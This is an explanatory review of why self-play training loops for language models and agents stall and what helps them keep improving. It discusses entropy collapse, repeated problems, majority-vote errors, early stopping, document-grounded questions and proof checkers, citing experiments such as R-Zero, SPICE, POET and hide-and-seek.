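Liu and colleagues, who look for a "Goldilocks Zone" of learnable data, trained a 3-billion-parameter model for nine rounds with Absolute Zero, a self-play method. They estimated the epiplexity, or amount of learnable structure, in each round's tasks. For tasks in which the solver has to write the program, the estimates in thousands of bits were 76, 77, 459, 460, 77, 77, 462, 77 and 474. The estimates for the other two kinds of task also fluctuated without rising steadily, while the solver's reward rose overall on all three.

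Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that rising rewards can hide a lack of progress in what the loop generates. That may be right, but the numbers jump between about 77 and about 460, with nothing in between. It would be surprising if the tasks became six times richer and then reverted within two rounds.

The estimation method may have caused the rises and falls in estimated epiplexity. It trains a model on the tasks for several passes, finds the pass with the shortest total code, and uses the epiplexity at that pass. If two passes have almost equal totals, a tiny change in the data can change which one is selected and make the estimate jump. So the experiment shows no sign that structure grew steadily, but it is weak evidence that the structure itself rose and fell.

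### Falling policy entropy

One proposed cause of the stall is that the model stops exploring. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce policy entropy, here the variety in the model's choices of next token. As *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, rewarding a choice that is already likely concentrates the probabilities further, while rewarding an unlikely choice spreads them out. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives an approximation for a small update with step size $\eta$:

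$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\;\pi(a)A(a)\big).$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of choice $a$, and $A(a)$ is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%. If only the common answer earns a reward of 1, $A$ is 0.2 for that answer and −0.8 for the other. The covariance is then 0.071, and entropy falls by about $0.071\eta$. If only the rare answer earns the reward, entropy rises by the same amount. R-Zero rewards the solver for giving its most common answer, so its updates will usually reduce the entropy of the solver's answers, whether or not the common answer is right.

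Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple law to the relationship between entropy $H$ and performance $R$ during training:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a maximum of $b-a$ at zero entropy. If entropy has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1 nats, for example, the law implies that the run has made 87% of its possible gain. But the law describes reinforcement learning on existing problems with checkable answers, without measures to keep entropy up. It may not hold in a proposer–solver loop, where the problems change every round.

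Entropy falls in self-play. Chae and colleagues saw this when they trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with Absolute Zero. Entropy fell more slowly when they stopped updating the proposer role, perhaps because the model then received fewer updates. But entropy also falls without self-play. When Dineen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on an ordinary set of school maths problems, its entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.10 in 100 steps.

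Keeping entropy up does not reliably prevent a stall. Dineen and colleagues applied two of Cui's methods, KL-Cov and Clip-Cov, to R-Zero's proposer. Both restrain updates to the tokens that contribute most to the covariance above. At 8 billion parameters, they raised the solver's average accuracy from 39.4% to about 41.5%. At 4 billion, one method gave 37.0% and the other 38.7%, compared with 38.3% for ordinary R-Zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes reinforcement-learning runs without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed up but accuracy fluctuated.

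Some evidence points the other way. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that other researchers improved performance by minimising entropy, and treats the causal link as an open question. In Wang's bare loop, policy entropy fluctuated and gave no clear warning of the decline.

Low entropy may also do harm less directly. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models that lose more entropy are also worse at judging how likely they are to be right. R-Zero estimates how hard a question is from how often the solver's answers agree. If the solver gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten, R-Zero classes the question as easy and discards it.

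### Repeated problems in different words

There is stronger evidence that proposers run out of new kinds of problem. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of questions in the same batch. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits shares few words with one about the wheels of different vehicles, but both require the same pair of equations. The proposer can also repeat a question from an earlier round without penalty.

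Li and colleagues found both kinds of repetition. They asked GPT-4o, an outside model, whether each new question was equivalent to any of the three most similar earlier ones. Under R-Zero, the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% over the run, even as the repetition penalty fell. Round-to-round information gain could miss some of this repetition because it compares each round only with the previous one.

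Dineen and colleagues found that most of the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds. At 4 billion parameters, average agreement between the solver's answers rose from 0.50 to 0.86, so most of the new questions had become too easy to pass the filter. At 8 billion, it rose from 0.71 to 0.92. A standard measure of repeated wording stayed flat throughout.

They also tested the effect of the questions separately from the loop. They took the last round's questions from several 8-billion-parameter runs, kept those whose answers an outside model confirmed, and used each set to train a fresh 4-billion-parameter model. Questions from ordinary R-Zero raised average accuracy from 30.1% to 38.2%, while a more varied set from a method called vocabulary dropout raised it from the same starting point to 41.3%.

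So variety helped, but the ordinary questions were still useful. Five rounds of ordinary R-Zero had raised the 8-billion-parameter solver's average by only half a point, from 38.9% to 39.4%, yet questions from the same run improved a fresh model by eight points. Correct answers probably account for part of the difference, and the fresh model probably also had more to learn from the questions.

### Wrong answers that most attempts agree on

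A majority vote can also teach the solver mistakes. Suppose the solver answers a question ten times, giving 12 four times, 15 three times, and three other answers once each. The correct answer is 15, but the loop rewards 12, which makes the solver more likely to give that answer next time.

Such errors are common. Dineen and colleagues found that 56% to 81% of the proposer's answers were correct in the first round, depending on the setup, but only about 32% to 39% were correct in the last. Their version of R-Zero trains the solver on the proposer's stated answer instead of the majority vote, so these figures do not measure how often the majority vote is wrong. But both versions look for hard questions by checking whether the solver's answers disagree, and they can disagree either because a question is hard or because it makes no sense.

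Wrong answers cannot fully explain the stalling. Wang's bare loop checked answers against the correct ones, yet it declined more than any other loop in the study. In Dineen's experiments, solvers improved on average despite training on many wrong answers.

### When checking is no easier than solving

Liu and colleagues argue that self-play works because writing and checking a problem are often easier than solving it. A model can then supervise a solver that does better than the model's own first attempts. If the solver improves while the proposer and checker do not, the problems become too simple and the feedback stops helping.

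Majority voting shows how this advantage can disappear. Suppose there are two possible answers and a solver is right 60% of the time. The majority of nine independent attempts is right 73% of the time, so the vote is a better guide than a single attempt. If training then makes the solver give the same answer every time, the majority is exactly as accurate as one attempt, and the solver has nothing more to learn from it. (If the solver starts out right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 27% of the time, and training on it makes the solver worse.)

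This explanation is plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not test it directly, and it applies less well to Absolute Zero. Running a program gives the right output however good the solver becomes. Absolute Zero still runs out of useful problems because, according to Liu and colleagues, its proposer tends to produce trivial tasks, such as programs that return their input.

Wang's bare loop also had room to improve when it stopped. At round 15, it solved 28.9% of test problems on a typical attempt, but it solved 55.6% at least once in eight attempts. A reliable checker could therefore have found much better answers than the model usually gave, at least on those problems.

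### Remembering past problems and comparing skills

Li and colleagues designed R-Diverse to address both kinds of repetition. A separate coding model turns each question into a short program that solves it, with neutral names in place of chickens or wheels. Another model converts the program into a list of numbers, so questions with similar solutions have similar lists. R-Diverse penalises a new question if it is too close to any past question, or to past questions on average. It also mixes older questions into the solver's training, so the solver is less likely to forget them.

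After five rounds, R-Diverse averaged 52.6% on the maths benchmarks at 4 billion parameters, 3.5 points above R-Zero after three rounds. When both ran for three rounds, the lead was 1.6 points. At 8 billion parameters, the lead was 1.8 points with the extra rounds and 0.7 without them. Most of the benefit therefore came from being able to continue for longer. At 4 billion parameters, removing both the penalty for resembling past questions and the reuse of old ones lowered the score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing words lowered it by 2.1.

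The new questions were also harder. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the first-round solver got 55% of first-round questions right but only 41% of fifth-round questions. The latest solver at that point got 50.5% of the fifth-round questions right. This is good evidence that the loop was still producing abilities that earlier solvers lacked.

R-Diverse did not keep improving, though. By GPT-4o's count, 53% of the last round's questions were still duplicates. In Wang's 15-round run, R-Diverse peaked at 49.9% in round 8 and ended at 45.5%. It also depends on a separate coding model, so it is not a completely closed loop.

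### Blocking some of the proposer's words

Vocabulary dropout is a cruder way to get variety. For each batch, Dineen and colleagues block a random 15% or 25% of the tokens in the proposer's vocabulary, except those needed for formatting. Because the blocked tokens change with each batch, the proposer can't rely on a fixed template.

At 8 billion parameters, blocking 25% raised the solver's average accuracy from 39.4% to 43.8%. At 4 billion, the same setting lowered it from 38.3% to 36.5%, while blocking 15% raised it to 39.3%. The largest gains at 8 billion were on competition problems, where the results were noisy. On one such test, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 51.7%, with standard errors of 7.7 and 3.6 points.

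Dineen and colleagues suggest that the larger model can more easily find other ways to say the same thing. The number of questions the solver could use to learn fits this account. At 8 billion parameters, blocking 25% of tokens doubled the number of questions that passed the filter and had correct answers, from 163 to 325. At 4 billion, the questions became more varied, but the number of usable ones barely changed, from 275 to 269.

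### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop before the decline. Wang and colleagues compared stopping rules on six loops, including R-Zero, Absolute Zero and R-Diverse, all with 4 billion parameters:

| When to stop | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| After round 15 | 39.0% |
| When round-to-round information gain stays low for two rounds | 46.3% |
| When accuracy on held-out problems stops rising | 47.0% |
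| At the best round, known in hindsight | 47.2% |

Information gain worked nearly as well as testing the model directly, and it does not require problems with known answers. Developers who have such problems would get slightly better results by testing the model on them.

Wang and colleagues also used the gain within each round to give more weight to questions and answers that the small model predicted poorly. In a separate comparison at 4 billion parameters, this weighting raised average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks from 50.2% to 51.3%. Early stopping alone raised it to 52.5%, and the two together raised it to 53.6%, so early stopping accounted for more than half of the combined improvement.

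## Larger task spaces and outside information

Stopping a self-play loop early keeps it from losing its gains, but doesn't give the model anything more to learn. A much larger space of tasks can, and so can an outside source, such as documents or a program that checks proofs. In several experiments, loops with one of these additions kept improving for longer, although few runs went on long enough to show where the improvement would stop.

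### Novel to whom, and for how long

Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting the product at time $T$ after seeing everything up to time $t$. Novelty requires that for every $t<T$ there is a $T'>T$ with $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$, and learnability requires $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$ whenever $t<t'<T$.

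Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the observer's memory as well as on the system. Suppose someone reads Wikipedia articles in order of increasing difficulty. At first, each article is harder to predict than the last, and earlier articles help the reader predict later ones. Once the reader's memory is full, however, they may have forgotten the definition of a derivative by the time they reach the chain rule, and a longer reading history no longer helps.

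No finite run can show that a system will stay open-ended forever, so Hughes and colleagues judge open-endedness over a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world. It kept acquiring new abilities for about a month before novelty began to level off. They attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the agent's network size. A huge number of tasks may therefore not be enough to sustain novelty, presumably because many of them require the same skills.

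### Six phases of hide-and-seek

In board games, the only thing that changes from one game to the next is how the opponent plays. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, gave OpenAI's agents a world they could also rearrange. One to three hiders and one to three seekers play among randomly placed walls, boxes and ramps, which they can move and lock in place. The hiders get a head start. They score 1 while all of them are out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers score the opposite. Nothing rewards the agents for touching objects, but they learned to use them anyway:

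| Episodes so far | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps far away from the shelter |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

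The researchers had expected the sequence to end when the hiders learned to lock the ramps. If they had stopped at 300 million episodes, almost 200 million episodes without a new phase would have seemed to support that expectation. A long plateau is therefore weak evidence that a loop has run out of new behaviour.

Baker and colleagues found no new phases after the sixth. They consider the space of strategies in this world bounded and think the agents are unlikely to progress further. When the researchers varied the world less from game to game, fewer phases appeared.

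The researchers also tested whether the agents had learned reusable skills. Agents trained on hide-and-seek did better than untrained ones on three of five new tasks, such as locking a box and returning to the starting point. But they were slightly slower at learning to build a shelter around an object, even though they had built shelters throughout training. New behaviour in the game therefore did not always give the agents skills they could use elsewhere. Riding on boxes, for example, works only because the simulator lets agents push themselves along while standing on a box they are holding.

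### Obstacle courses that evolve with their solvers

In hide-and-seek, people designed the world, and the agents only provided opponents for one another. POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) generates its own worlds. It maintains a population of obstacle courses, each paired with a two-legged agent that is learning to cross it. It creates new courses by randomly altering ones that agents already handle well, discards those that are too easy or too hard, and keeps the most novel of the rest. It also regularly tests agents on one another's courses. If an agent does better on a course than the agent paired with it, POET replaces the paired agent with a copy of the better one.

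*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) introduced ANNECS, a measure of whether this process is still producing anything new. ANNECS counts the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any agent produced so far and that some agent later solved. The first condition excludes courses that existing agents can already cross, and the second excludes impossible ones. *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) treats a rising count as a sign that the algorithm is still creating novel and interesting environments.

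In the original POET, the total levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. That version described each course by a few numbers, such as stump height and gap width, so it gradually ran out of different courses. Enhanced POET draws the ground with a small neural network that turns each horizontal position into a height. Because the network can grow, it can in principle draw any landscape. Its total was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000 iterations, though somewhat more slowly after 30,000.

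The larger space of courses probably accounts for most of this difference. Enhanced POET also has a new measure of novelty, based on whether a course changes the ranking of the agents, and it is stricter about replacing agents. When the researchers tested these two changes separately on the old kind of course, neither affected the variety or difficulty of the courses. The new novelty measure still matters because the old one, which compared hand-picked numbers describing each course, cannot be applied to arbitrary landscapes.

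Wang, Lehman and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses taking longer to learn, not to a shortage of courses. But they expect the total to stop rising eventually, when no new courses remain that a simple two-legged agent could physically cross. The total also depends on the observer. A long series of slightly rougher hills could keep challenging the agents while teaching a human very little, like the repeated variations on the cyclic attack in Go.

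POET did produce abilities that were hard to get in other ways. The researchers took courses that POET had solved and trained new agents directly on them, with the same amount of computation. They also tried starting agents on flat ground and gradually raising the obstacles. Both approaches worked on courses from early in a run but did far worse on later ones. Agents in POET could learn the skills for those later courses by first training on other courses that nobody would have thought to use as preparation.

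### Pretraining without any natural data

The space of all possible programs is about as large as a task space can be. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) used such a space to train two networks in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. One network, the generator, writes short programs for a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. The other, the learner, trains to predict the programs' output one byte at a time. Both start with random weights, and neither trains on natural data such as text or images.

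Rewarding the generator for output that is hard to predict would not work, because a program can achieve that by printing random bytes. The researchers instead reward output that builds on what the learner has recently been learning. If $L(y)$ is the learner's loss on output $y$, the reward is

$$r=\big|\langle\nabla L(y),\;P\odot(\theta_{\text{half}}-\theta_{\text{now}})\rangle\big|,$$

where $\theta_{\text{now}}$ is the learner's current weights, $\theta_{\text{half}}$ is its weights halfway through training so far, and $P$ rescales each weight's contribution as the training algorithm does. The reward is large when training on $y$ would move the weights along the line they have been following. Output that the learner has already mastered barely moves the weights, and noise should move them in unrelated directions, so both earn little.

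Within 512 rounds, the generator found programs that print the Fibonacci numbers. There were none among 164 million randomly written programs, the equivalent of more than 53,000 rounds.

They then tested the learner on natural data it had never seen. These are the losses in bits per byte for learners with a million parameters, averaging the predictions of four networks. Guessing uniformly among all 256 byte values costs 8 bits:

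| Data | Trained on the generator's programs | Trained on random programs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| C source code | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| Human DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The learner had picked up patterns, such as repetition, that occur in many kinds of data. Both columns draw on the same space of programs, so a large space alone was not enough, and the loop also had to find the useful parts of it.

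As a model of text, though, the small learner was very poor. Knowing only how often each character occurs in English brings the cost down to roughly 4 to 5 bits. Larger learners did better, and the lowest loss $L$ achieved with a given amount of compute $C$ followed

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

For web text, $\alpha$ was 0.123, so ten times the compute removes about a quarter of the gap between the current loss and the floor $E$. Published exponents for models trained on text range from 0.048 to 0.099, so the same increase in compute would remove 10% to 20% of the gap.

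These exponents measure only how quickly the loss approaches its floor, so they do not show that self-play predicts text as well as ordinary training does. Cowsik and colleagues expect a higher floor for self-play, because no amount of computation on invented programs can supply names, dates or the spelling of English words. They call this contingent information and distinguish it from universal structure, which many kinds of data share. The loss kept falling with compute over the range they fitted, but the formula implies it will eventually level off. The largest models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues at the scale of current language models.

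Self-play was more useful as preparation for ordinary training. A model with 24.4 million parameters needed 320 million bytes of sound recordings if it started from self-play and 496 million if it started from random weights. For photographs, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. The models that started from self-play stayed ahead throughout, but the gap had narrowed considerably by the end. The comparison doesn't count the training done during self-play.

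There is some evidence that the loop kept producing new structure. The researchers collected the programs generated up to various points in training and trained a fresh learner on each collection. Later collections had steadily higher epiplexity, and learners trained on them predicted text, sounds and images better. In the Absolute Zero run described earlier, by contrast, epiplexity fluctuated without rising. But the fresh learners started untrained, so these results do not measure how much the original learner could still gain. Later collections also combined programs from a longer stretch of training, which may have made them more varied.

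The loop's main input was computing time. People also supplied the machine's instruction set, chose the reward after trying several, and used losses on text and DNA to select training settings. These choices gave the loop a little information about natural data, but far less than training on that data would.

### Questions taken from documents

Facts about the world have to come from outside, and documents are an obvious source. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), one language model plays two roles in a loop. The challenger reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in it, and the reasoner has to answer without seeing the passage. The challenger's reward is highest when the reasoner succeeds half the time. With eight attempts per question, the reward is 1 if four are right and about 0.37 if one or seven are.

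Like R-Zero's proposer, the challenger therefore looks for questions of medium difficulty. But the correct answer comes from the document instead of a majority vote. These are average scores on 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning for a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| R-Zero | 39.5% |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7% |
| Questions from a fixed model with 32 billion parameters | 43.0% |
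| SPICE | 44.9% |

The challenger can generate harder questions from the same passage as training continues. Early in training, it used a text about the solar system to generate a question about the Moon's diameter, which the text states. Later, it used the same text to generate a question about an alien planet with perfect solar eclipses. Finding the answer, the planet's distance from its star, takes several steps.

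In a separate comparison, removing the documents lowered the final score from 43.9% to 40.7%. Documents supply both new subject matter and reliable answers, so this test cannot show which mattered more. Keeping the documents but switching the challenger's reward to Absolute Zero's had a similarly large effect, lowering the score from 44.9% to 40.7%.

Liu, Jin and colleagues describe the documents as a nearly inexhaustible source, but their experiment did not come close to exhausting them. They used 20,000 documents and drew 128 in each of 640 training steps, so each document came up about four times on average. The model was still improving at the end, and its performance might have levelled off in a longer run.

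### Proof checkers and invented theorems

A proof checker reliably determines whether a proof is valid, though it supplies no facts about the world. Self-play is therefore attractive for theorem proving, since a model can invent any number of statements and use Lean, a language for writing formal mathematics, to check its proofs of them.

In theory, such a loop could keep going for a long time. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. The conjecturer, which invents new statements, takes a random walk through the network. They prove that if the network is well connected, the set of proved theorems grows exponentially, given certain assumptions about how well the prover learns. But the additional theorems may not be worth knowing. Chen and Li note that conjecturers tend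 to drift towards artificially complex statements, and propose a diversity measure to counter this.

Real systems have this problem even though the checker is never wrong. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), an earlier system called STP tended to produce conjectures on a few topics, even when it started from varied examples. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* describes an attempt to prevent this by giving the loop 3,323 target problems, most originally written by people, and prompting the conjecturer for simpler problems related to those the solver has not yet solved. A third copy of the model, the guide, scores each invented problem for relevance and clarity.

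The conjecturer's reward is the guide's score multiplied by the share of the solver's attempts that fail. For example, if the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts at a problem, the conjecturer earns 0.75 times the guide's score. It earns nothing for problems the solver never solves or for the easiest 30%.

With the guide, a 7-billion-parameter model was still solving new target problems late in a run of 200 rounds. By the end, it had solved more of them than a 671-billion-parameter model solved with four attempts per problem. Without the guide, more than 80% of the invented problems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", and inventing problems stopped helping the solver with the targets. A conjecturer that never trained didn't work well either, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it produced.

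The loop needed correct verdicts, targets from outside, and a judgement of which invented problems were worthwhile. People had repeatedly adjusted the guide's instructions after looking at flawed problems, and another company's model had supplied examples of how the guide should format its scores.

The self-play run still seemed to be heading for a limit. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of targets solved and estimated a ceiling 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets. The estimate changed by only about 1.1% when they left out parts of the data. A fixed list of targets imposes a limit anyway, since the share solved cannot exceed 100%.

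### Choosing or generating text by its epiplexity

Su and colleagues tried using epiplexity to choose a model's training data. When the method selects from existing collections of text, people have written all the data, and the method decides only how much to take from each collection. As described earlier, the gains were small.

When the method generates text, the only new input is computing time. In the generation experiment described earlier, the generator and the learner both started from GPT-2, an early language model. After some further training on each task, the learner averaged 76.7% on the language tests, compared with 73.9% for the original GPT-2. But a learner trained on text from a generator that never changed scored 76.0%, so most of the gain did not depend on the epiplexity reward. Every learner trained on generated text also became worse at predicting real text.

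The method made essentially no difference when the starting weights were random. The generator seems to have drawn out what GPT-2 had already learned from human writing. Cowsik and colleagues did get a model to learn usefully from random weights, perhaps because a computer ran the programs their generator wrote. A short program can produce output with far more structure than the generator that wrote it has learned, whereas an untrained text generator produces only gibberish. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments differ in many other ways. Su and colleagues got their best results by mixing generated text with real text.

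### Three proposed requirements

Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that a language-model loop can keep improving only if its roles differ in useful ways, its capacity to learn grows, and it can seek out information from outside. The evidence for each condition is uneven, and nobody has tested all three together.

The first requirement follows from their argument that checking is easier than solving. To preserve that advantage, the proposer and checker should improve along with the solver. Experiments support this for the proposer. SPICE improved less when its challenger did not train, and the theorem-proving loop stalled with a fixed conjecturer. The theorem-proving run does not support it for the checker, because the solver kept learning for 200 rounds while neither Lean nor the guide improved. A checker may need to improve only where checking is difficult, as in judging an essay.

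Liu, Qi and colleagues did not train a loop that meets this requirement, but they measured the epiplexity of coding tasks written by models of different strengths. They found that stronger proposers wrote tasks with more structure. As the model learning from the tasks got larger, the measured structure first rose and then fell. They suggest that the largest models memorised the tasks. These measurements show that the roles matter but not that the proposed design prevents stalling.

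Increasing a network's capacity during training is still mostly a proposal. AdA's plateau and the better results of larger models in zero-data pretraining suggest that a small network can limit how far a learning loop improves, but the networks in those experiments did not grow during training. KataGo's developers enlarged its network several times and it kept improving, but they changed other things as well. A proper test would compare a network that grows during self-play with one that starts at the larger size.

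SPICE tests only part of the third requirement. It shows that outside documents can help, but it picks them at random from a fixed collection, whereas Liu, Qi and colleagues want the proposer to look for documents that address the solver's current mistakes. They acknowledge that this is a major challenge, because the model has to identify gaps in its own knowledge. Outside information doesn't seem necessary for every kind of progress, since zero-data pretraining improved predictions of text and images without it.

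Their overall criterion, that the amount of learnable information must rise from round to round, is stricter than continued learning requires. A model could keep learning from a loop that supplied the same amount of unfamiliar structure each round, as long as it had the capacity to store it.
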